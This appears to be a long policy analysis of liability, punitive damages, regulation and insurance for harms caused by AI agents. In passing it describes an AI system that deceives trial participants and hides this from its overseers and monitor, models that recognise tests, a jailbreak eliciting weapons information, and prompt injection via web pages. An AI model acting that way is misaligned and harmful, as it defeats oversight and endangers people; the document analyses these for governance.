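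The bill's rule on deployers does more to answer the objection. A deployer can leave the case only if the developer is available and solvent, so one that chose an unreachable developer would remain a possible defendant. If the deployer had to cover the $200,000 in expected harm, the foreign model would cost it $1 million. A foreign model with $300,000 of expected harm would cost $1.1 million, making the safer domestic model cheaper. But the bill as Mondaq describes it makes deployers liable mainly for misuse and unauthorised changes, so the foreign model would keep some of its advantage. To remove that advantage completely, a legislature would have to make the deployer liable in place of the missing developer, as an importer is in the EU.

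By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would leave the advantage in place. The institute stresses that liability would fall only on the most advanced developers, not on deployers or users (Future of Life Institute, 2026). If an American company caused a catastrophe with a foreign model, the company would face only existing law, and it might be impossible to collect damages from the strictly liable developer.

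Making deployers pay works only if they have something to lose. Mindgard, a British security company, got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A hospital supplier that used the model would have reason to add its own safeguards, but a criminal who downloaded it would not. A California court would probably be unable to make either the criminal or Moonshot pay.

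## Losses larger than the company can pay

A victim who wins a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. If a company with $5 billion in assets causes a $100 billion loss, it will go bankrupt and leave at least $95 billion unpaid.

The shortfall also gives the company less reason to prevent accidents. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. An electric utility worth $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

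Catalini and colleagues' argument about tail risk gave no reason why ℓ, the share of harm a company pays for in their model, should fall as losses grow. A company's limited assets provide one. A strictly liable company with $5 billion in assets pays for all of a $1 billion loss, 5 per cent of a $100 billion loss and 0.5 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. Weil wrote in the magazine Noema that once a loss is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much bigger the loss might be.

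### Why negligence can work better than strict liability

Suppose this company's agents have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and a $4 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would cut society's expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, so it is well worth buying.

Under strict liability, the company can lose no more than the $5 billion it has. Its expected loss is $5 million without the precaution and $2.5 million with it, so it will not spend $4 million on the precaution to save $2.5 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the full $5 million expected loss, so the company takes it.

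Shavell proved the general result. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the loss and y the company's assets, with y smaller than L. The socially optimal level of care, x*, minimises x + p(x)L. A strictly liable company that maximises its average return instead minimises x + p(x)y, so it takes less care than x*. Under negligence, it takes care x* as long as x* is less than the lowest x + p(x)y it could achieve by taking less care. Some companies with assets below L meet that condition, but the poorest do not.

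| Company's assets | Saving from the precaution under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the company spend the $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $1.5 million | $3 million | Under neither rule |
| $5 billion | $2.5 million | $5 million | Only under negligence |
| $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Under both rules |

The negligence rule loses its advantage if a court would not hold the company negligent for leaving out the precaution. If there is a 70 per cent chance that it would, the company expects to pay $3.5 million, which is less than the $4 million it saves by skipping the precaution. The chance has to exceed 80 per cent before the company is better off taking the precaution. A chance that high seems plausible for a standard access control, but less so for a new model-testing method that few people understand.

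Neither rule stops the company from running agents too dangerous to run at all. Under strict liability, it will go ahead with any deployment that earns more than $5 million, although the expected harm is $100 million. Under negligence, it will take the precaution and go ahead with any deployment that earns more than $4 million, although $50 million of expected harm remains.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. If it takes money, a company heading for bankruptcy is partly spending what its victims would have collected, so care costs the company less. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability then leads to more care than a negligence rule does. In the example, though, this effect is worth only about $2,000 to the company (a 0.05 per cent chance of losing $4 million less), far too little to change its decision. It would matter more for a company that spent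 a large part of its assets on safety.

### Ramakrishnan's use of the result

Ramakrishnan uses this point to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. He imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more dangerous one, which is also more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. He adds that a company's lawyers can use this prospect to argue for better testing, whereas under strict liability they could not promise management any such protection.

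His more detailed example supports negligence less than he suggests. In it, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes to reduce a 2 per cent risk of a $200 billion loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability | Cost plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
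| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic programme. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the other two. He is right about the advanced programme. If a court requires that programme, the developer will pay $50 million to escape liability, because the alternative costs $60 million.

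But the comprehensive programme is best for society, and a court that applied Learned Hand's test correctly would require it. It costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions. The developer would do better to buy the basic programme and accept that a court would find it negligent. A stricter standard would therefore make this developer less careful. A negligence rule helps when the right precautions are cheap compared with the company's assets multiplied by the probability of disaster, and many precautions against rare catastrophes will not be cheap by that measure.

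### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harm beyond its capitalisation, and recommends regulation for such risks. Weil's reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), argues that courts could charge companies for these risks earlier, when something smaller goes wrong.

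Weil proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. He would award them when an AI system causes harm that the company can pay for, but in a way that suggests the system could have caused a catastrophe. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI that monitors it. Some participants fall ill and sue. The company was lucky that the system's willingness to deceive came to light in a single drug trial rather than in a catastrophe.

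Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost is $100 million, but the company would expect to pay almost none of it through ordinary damages. If the system also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a related $10 million accident, a court could make the company expect to pay the $100 million by adding $10 billion to the $10 million in compensation for that accident, because 1 per cent of $10 billion is $100 million.

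Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect, here $100 million. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, $10 million. C_T is the total compensation the company expected to owe when it deployed the system, 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000. E_P measures how much precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of E_P across all accidents the company could pay for. If E_P and E_A are equal, the award S is $10 billion. If preventing this kind of accident does little to prevent a catastrophe, the award is smaller.

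The post suggests estimating C_T, the divisor, from the harm the system has actually done, which can make the award too small. In the example, that harm is $10 million, so the award would be only $100 million. The company has a 1 per cent chance of paying it, so it would expect to pay $1 million for a $100 million risk. Weil's figures for the drug trial have the same problem. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system posed a 0.2 per cent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He sets the punitive damages at $2 billion, the expected cost of that catastrophe. That is enough only if the system was certain to cause an accident like the one in the trial. If the chance was 10 per cent, the award should be $20 billion.

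### Will a smaller accident come first?

Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that near-miss damages do not deter a danger that gives no warning. For these damages to work, he argued in an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), each dangerous system needs only a good chance of causing a smaller accident first. No accident has to happen if companies expect to pay for one. He says one could happen if a badly behaved system has only a narrow goal and does not try to avoid getting caught, or if it attempts something ambitious and fails. He does not claim to know how likely such accidents are, and he calls a shortage of them a real concern.

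In the incidents of 2026, agents did limited damage that could have been worse. This is some evidence that warnings will come before a catastrophe. But the incidents all involved computers, so they are weak evidence about other risks such as biological weapons, where the first successful misuse could itself be catastrophic.

Someone also has to notice the accident and take it to court. At least two of the three organisations that Claude models entered had not noticed. If half of all warning accidents go undetected, the award in the example has to double to $20 billion. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, have long argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape liability.

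Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for instance by training a model to avoid the particular tricks that led to earlier lawsuits. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen and said courts should therefore give heavy weight to the elasticity terms, E_P and E_A. His formula also guards against it, because if a company halves the chance of the small accident and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, C_T halves and each award doubles, so the company saves nothing on punitive damages. This works only if the company can pay the larger award.

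### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

If the catastrophic risk in the example were 1 in 1 million rather than 1 in 10,000, the correct award would fall from $10 billion to $100 million. Experts disagree so widely about these risks that each side could find a witness to support its figure.

Weil's post proposes testing the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it and the chance that a capable model would do so. If each is 1 per cent, the risk from that route is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from all the routes gives a minimum for N. The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable company would have seen it at the time of training or deployment. The chance that a capable model would act is especially hard to measure because models may recognise a test, as Anthropic's newer models did in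 September's simulated replay.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects the courts' estimates to be improvised and highly variable. Companies might then find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. He also doubts that smaller accidents clearly related to a catastrophic risk will be easy to find.

Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of that risk. A jury makes its estimate later than a regulator, when it can learn from a real failure. He is right about regulators, but ordinary strict liability does not require such an estimate. Shavell points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) that a tax on a dangerous activity requires the state to estimate the expected harm, whereas liability requires only that injurers pay for harm that has happened. Near-miss damages lack this advantage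 and resemble a tax that falls due when there is an accident.

Weil also told AXRP that juries don't need to be precise, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. This works only if companies can pay whatever juries award. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of all juries would award nothing and half would award $20 billion. The average award would be correct, but a company with $10 billion in assets would pay only $5 billion on average.

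### Whether US law allows it

Under long-standing American doctrine, plaintiffs can win punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that they could rarely prove this in AI cases. Constitutional due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that it would rarely uphold more than a single-digit multiple. The award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, and the company would expect to pay $900,000 for a risk that costs others $100 million.

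Weil answers that punitive damages are mainly meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages do not deter enough, a purpose that has nothing to do with malice. State courts can drop the malice requirement, but he told AXRP that they probably won't. Polinsky and Shavell, who had more prestige, made a similar case decades ago, and the courts did not adopt it.

A legislature could drop the malice requirement by statute, and could do so before the first case. Courts cannot announce a policy in advance, as Weil says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. Companies may make the most dangerous decisions before any lawsuit ends. Weil has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York, but the programme's host describes them as dealing with developers' strict liability rather than near-miss damages. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Supreme Court by giving companies fair notice.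 It might, but notice is only part of the Court's concern, and no statute can override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

### Whether the company can pay the award

A company with $5 billion in assets cannot pay $10 billion in near-miss damages. If the smaller accident that triggers them has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the company expects to pay $50 million, half of the $100 million that the catastrophic risk costs others. This is still far better than ordinary strict liability, under which a 1 in 10,000 chance of bankruptcy gives an expected payment of $500,000, a hundredth as much. The company would bear the full $100 million only if the smaller accident had about a 2 per cent chance of happening.

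Limited assets also make the formula less effective at deterring companies from suppressing the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe. If this company halves the chance of the small accident without making a catastrophe less likely, its expected payment falls from $50 million to $25 million.

Weil would therefore also require insurance, although he told AXRP that current policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers barring companies with too few assets instead, and warns that this can exclude some companies that should operate.

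### When nobody is left to sue

If an AI system killed everyone, or did so much damage that courts stopped working, nobody could collect compensation. The company's owners would presumably die too, which gives them some reason for caution, but their lives would be a tiny part of the loss.

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a company with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion, for an expected gain of $50 billion. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that figure, a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion, before counting future generations. The gamble is therefore good for the company even though its expected cost to the world is greater than the expected gain.

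Courts would have to collect that $80 billion through near-miss damages for survivable accidents. The award would have to be $8 trillion if the company had a 1 per cent chance of such an accident, and $80 billion even if the accident were certain. Making the state pay instead would not help because, as Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. The law can prevent such a gamble only by acting beforehand, which for companies that could not pay the near-miss award means restricting what they may build or deploy.

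### Rules set in advance

A regulator can penalise a company before a catastrophe happens, so it can use penalties the company can afford. Suppose it requires the $4 million precaution in the first example and has a 50 per cent chance of catching a company that leaves it out. A fine of just over $8 million is then enough to make compliance worthwhile. A company with $5 billion could easily pay that fine, and so could one with $50 million, even though the smaller company would ignore the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit.

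*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares liability and regulation on four criteria: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation because developers know more about their models than officials do, and liability lets them choose their own precautions. Weil puts most weight on this point. He argues that nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability, so no regulator can write rules that would do it. Rules can enforce established practices, but a company that expects to pay for the risks it creates also has reason to look for better ones. However, the advantage is smaller for the forms of liability that work best against catastrophes, because a court has to identify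 the right precaution to apply negligence and estimate the risk to award near-miss damages.

The case for regulation is stronger where a loss could bankrupt the company or where the company might escape a lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. An inspector can also miss things, but does not need a victim to come forward.

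The cost of running each system depends on how many companies there are to check. Courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to check safe and dangerous companies alike. It would be wasteful to inspect every café that uses a purchasing agent, but inspecting the few developers of the most advanced models would cost much less and could prevent much larger losses. Overall, the criteria favour liability for ordinary, traceable accidents and regulation for catastrophic risks. Shavell likewise would leave typical accidents in other activities mainly to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

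Shavell notes that regulation, like negligence, does not make a company that follows the rules pay for the harm it still causes, so the company may take on too much dangerous work. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since prison can deter people who have too little money to lose. But prosecutors would often have to prove intent, and they face that obstacle over the July intrusion.

Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and liable companies can escape payment. The two also reinforce each other. Courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, so if a rule required the $4 million precaution, the chance that a court would penalise a company for omitting it could rise above the necessary 80 per cent.

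Both sides of the AI debate accept some mix of liability and regulation, so they are closer than their titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they want both. Weil told AXRP that he accepts some safety rules, as long as the law creating them states that they do not displace lawsuits. Ramakrishnan defends negligence at length but concludes that strong regulation in advance is urgently needed.

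California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers of the most advanced models to adopt and disclose safety protocols. Because the companies write the protocols, officials need less expertise than they would under detailed rules. A developer could comply with a weak protocol, but if it published a strong one and ignored it, a future plaintiff could cite a precaution the developer had failed to take.

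## Insurance and financial guarantees

If a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, the law can make it arrange payment before it takes the risk. A capital requirement makes the company keep a minimum amount of its own money in the business. A bond sets aside the company's cash for future victims or commits a guarantor to pay them. Under compulsory insurance, the company pays a yearly premium and an insurer compensates victims up to a limit. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, much as most drivers must insure their cars.

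Capital is the least secure of these guarantees. If a developer's agents caused a catastrophe, the developer would probably lose much of its value, so the capital could be gone just when victims needed it. A bond is safer because the developer can't access it.

### How a guarantee changes the company's choice

The company in the earlier example had $5 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss. Under strict liability, it would not spend $4 million on a precaution that halved that chance. The table shows how different guarantees change its decision, assuming that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

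| Guarantee | Company's saving from the precaution | Does it spend the $4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million | No |
| Capital requirement of $10 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| $50 million policy, cheaper with the precaution | $2.525 million | No |
| $100 billion policy, cheaper with the precaution | $50 million | Yes |
| $100 billion policy, same price either way | $0 | No |

A policy with a low limit barely affects the decision, because the insurer has little at stake and can offer a discount of only $25,000. A large policy at a fixed price is worse than no policy, because the company no longer risks even its own $5 billion. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care.

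A capital requirement avoids moral hazard but is expensive. To put the full $100 billion at stake, the company would have to raise another $95 billion. If investors wanted a return of 5 per cent, the extra capital would cost $4.75 billion a year to guard against an expected loss of $100 million. Insurance can be much cheaper because an insurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated risks.

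### The insurer as inspector

To offer a discount for a precaution, an insurer has to know that the customer has taken it. The insurer therefore has a reason to verify agents, while a deployer that pays for only part of the harm may not. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how insurers can refuse customers who do not meet a safety standard, charge careful customers less, audit or monitor customers, and reject claims from those who broke the terms of the policy. For example, an insurer could refuse to pay if a deployer had switched off the approval step for large purchases.

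An insurer may also pay for safety work that no single customer would fund. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so the owner gets only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gets most of it. Trout argues that an insurer covering many AI companies would have a similar reason to fund safety research. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, but he finished the underlying research before joining.

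### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses an older list by the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner into six conditions for insurability. AI agents make all six harder to meet to some degree.

| Condition | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | An attacker can exploit a known weakness at will |
| Insurers can estimate the frequency and size of losses | Claims data are scarce and models change within months |
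| Losses are independent of one another | Many customers use the same few models |
| The largest possible loss has a ceiling | A limit on each policy does not limit how many customers claim at once |
| Customers will pay a premium that covers the insurer's costs | Insurers need more capital when losses can coincide |
| Customers do not cause losses deliberately or take less care once insured | Employees may use agents without permission, and insured companies may supervise agents less |

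The café in the earlier example shows why chance is a problem. Its purchasing agent could read private data, read untrusted web pages and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because anyone who hides instructions in a web page can use it to steal data. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covered or excluded the combination itself. They recommend removing one of the three features before considering cover, and an insurer could enforce this by requiring the café to keep its payroll file away from the agent.

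Estimating losses is hard because agents change quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, finds that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. The report estimates that harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025, although it calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions. It also finds that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, so an insurer that looked only at the falling frequency might charge too little.

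Trout considers the shortage of claims data a distraction, since every new risk starts without any. Insurers can test an AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor, and they already know what many lawsuits cost. This argument is convincing for common failures but less so for rare ones. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, an insurer would need about 30,000 realistic tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

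### A thousand policies on one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total in a typical year differs from that average by about $3 million (the standard deviation), and $20 million would cover every claim in more than 99.8 per cent of years.

If all 1,000 agents run on one model and fail together, each customer's risk is unchanged and the expected total loss is still $10 million. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs $1 billion to be sure of paying. If capital costs 5 per cent a year, the premium for each policy rises from about $10,500 to about $59,500.

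Even a weak connection between failures matters. For n policies, each with probability p of a loss L, and a correlation of ρ between any two failures, the standard deviation is

L × √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

| Correlation (ρ) | 1,000 policies, expected loss $10 million | 10,000 policies, expected loss $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.1 million | $9.9 million |
| 0.01 | $10.4 million | $100 million |
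| 1 | $99.5 million | $995 million |

If failures are independent, selling ten times as many policies cuts the standard deviation of the insurer's total losses from about 31 per cent of the expected loss to 10 per cent. But a correlation of only 0.01 between failures keeps the standard deviation at about 100 per cent of the expected loss, however many policies the insurer sells.

According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, three companies supply the models for over 80 per cent of business deployments. Spreading policies among the three would only partly protect an insurer from many claims at once, because different developers' models make many of the same errors. Carrier Management (2026) describes insurers assessing each customer's system by its model, version and use. This helps them price individual policies, but an insurer must also count how many of its customers depend on each model.

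Insurers cover some correlated losses, such as losses from hurricanes. Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane is a recognisable event with a measurable strength, while a bad model update has no geographic path or agreed scale of severity. When agents share a model, a developer can sometimes repair them all at once, which could shorten a failure but would not undo payments the agents had already made.

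### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Most existing policies were written before agents became common and do not mention AI. Insurers call this exposure "silent" cover. A report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026. AIUC benefits from demand for specialist cover. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think the report overstates the danger.

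Silent cover also means insurers do little inspection so far. The AIUC report cites a survey of the Lloyd's market in London in which nearly half of underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but the gap suggests some underwriters know little about what they are insuring.

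In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage under product liability cover. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them.

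Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly enough to include systems that produce code, and expects disputes over what counts as "arising out of" it. He also explains that insurers worry one error could lead to thousands of claims, for example if a faulty AI inspection system on a production line passed thousands of defective items before anyone noticed.

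Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. Leung and colleagues list an "absolute" AI exclusion from W. R. Berkley that applies to policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover through revised definitions and application questions, so customers may not notice the change.

Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most were clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. QBE said that if an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident, its cyber policy still covers the loss. A company in Hugging Face's position could probably claim under its own cyber policy, because an outsider had broken in. The café would find it harder to claim, because its agent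 used access the owner had given it. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations.

Excluding AI agents' failures from insurance coverage has mixed effects on safety. A deployer with plenty of assets has more reason to check its agents once it must pay for their failures itself, but a small deployer may go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing.

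### Specialist cover for agents

As ordinary insurers withdraw, a small specialist market is forming. Leung and colleagues list these products among others:

| Seller | What it covers | Start and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Guarantees that AI sellers give about their systems' performance | Since 2018; no single published limit given |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | April 2025; up to $25 million since January 2026 |
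| AIUC | Agent liability, linked to an audit | July 2025; up to $50 million |
| Testudo | Liability for mid-sized businesses | January 2026; no limit given |

AIUC links its cover to its own standard, AIUC-1. Rune Kvist, one of AIUC's leaders, told Fortune (2025) that the standard resembles SOC 2, a security certification that software start-ups use to win the trust of business customers. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first to put into effect a policy backed by AIUC-1, which covers the actions of its voice agents. Another start-up, Harbor, wants to monitor its customers' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

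The argument that insurers make good inspectors assumes they lose money when an inspection fails. But most of these specialists are managing general agents, which design and sell policies that other companies back. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) lists Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re as Armilla's backers. A specialist that sets the standard and sells the policy without bearing most of the losses may be tempted to pass too many customers, unless its backers watch it closely or its pay depends on the claims.

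The limits are far below the losses that concern advocates of liability. AIUC's $50 million would pay for one destroyed set of hospital records in the earlier example, but it is only a twentieth of the $1 billion in property damage at which the Future of Life Institute's bill starts to apply. Large developers have also struggled to buy enough cover. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not get as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and says that Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

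No seller of specialist agent cover appears to have publicly reported paying a claim. Leung and colleagues found no published loss history for any of the specialist products they examined, and most were too new to have much of one. Ordinary policies seem to have paid for some AI losses. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. The survey counts all kinds of AI losses, so it is weak evidence about agents.

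Insurance coverage also does not match the AI failures that occur. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared the products with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual decline in accuracy, which caused none of the recorded incidents. Only three covered fraud using fake voices or images, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may be underreported because it happens inside companies, but the mismatch suggests that insurers have so far chosen risks they can define rather than the ones that cause the most problems.

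### Evidence from Texas oil wells

Small oil companies can also leave others to pay for the damage they cause. In 2001, a Texas law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to study the law's effects.

If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to escape clean-up costs, the law should have changed their behaviour most, because large drillers could already pay. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably from the two years before the law to the two years after it, while large drillers' violations showed no meaningful change. This difference makes it less likely that a general change, such as a shift in oil prices, explains the improvement.

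Insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, but some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower judges that the social cost of this production may have exceeded its benefit.

The best evidence that financial guarantees can reduce harm comes from a Texas rule for drillers, although part of the reduction came from driving out bad companies rather than improving them. A similar rule for AI agents might do less good, because Texas insurers could look up a driller's past violations, while most deployers have no comparable record. Without one, insurers might base premiums on company size and charge a careful start-up more than a careless large company.

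A guarantee also has to be large enough to cover the liability. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure*, an advocacy group's report on large oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020, found that the companies had bought $281 million in bonds against environmental liabilities that they themselves estimated at $1.6 billion. In Texas, the bankruptcy of a driller named Weatherly left the state to cover almost all of a $10 million shortfall, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Weatherly had paid its top executives $8.6 million in the year before. A legislature that set AI guarantees at whatever insurers currently offer could leave a much larger gap.

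### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring rare catastrophes. In 1957, private insurers would cover only about $60 million for each American reactor site. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government indemnity (a promise to pay the operator's liabilities) and capped liability at the combined total.

The industry has since taken over most of the government's part. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's commercial reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability still has a cap, so victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for further compensation.

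Each owner may have to pay for another owner's accident, so it has reason to care how the others run their plants. For a similar pool of six AI developers to reach $16 billion, each would have to contribute about $2.7 billion. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up would struggle to, and the pool would still cover less than a sixth of a $100 billion loss.

Insurers seem to have priced nuclear risk well with little data. Trout reports that by the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that is the difference between one incident every four years and one every 200. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

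After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, gave discounts for good performance. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but the federal regulator was also inspecting plants, and operators were learning from experience. There is also no group of uninsured plants for comparison.

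The mutual also had a direct reason to prevent accidents because it covered damage to its members' own plants, and a meltdown destroys the reactor as well as harming the neighbours. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's database may not damage its developer's property, so AI companies have less reason to form such a mutual unless liability law makes them pay for harm to outsiders.

### Have insurers reduced risk or only priced it?

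Other industries offer encouraging but weaker evidence. Premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s their professional society and insurers began pooling confidential claims data so that researchers could identify the causes of patient deaths. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that doctors who adopted the resulting practices received premium discounts of 15 to 25 per cent. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 per cent. Better equipment and training could account for some of the improvement, and the report does not separate their effects.

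The record in cyber insurance is more mixed. Insurers have persuaded many customers to adopt basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. But Trout also describes insurers providing lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's payments but makes another breach more likely. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer.

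Trout replies that even crude prices can help. If an insurer charges by the number of tasks an agent performs, regardless of the deployer's care, the premium doesn't encourage precautions but still discourages excessive use. This is the effect on activity that Shavell attributed to strict liability. The premium has this effect only if it is high enough to reflect the harm, and an insurer that covers at most $50 million has no reason to charge for harm above that amount.

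On this evidence, insurance reduces harm when the insurer would lose a lot from an accident and can tell careful customers from careless ones. In 2026, insurers of AI agents mostly have too little at stake, or too little information about their customers, to reduce harm in this way.

### Losses beyond private insurance

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above it. Insurers could also withdraw suddenly after the first large loss. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and they then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often require such cover before they lend, so some large construction projects stopped until the government stepped in.

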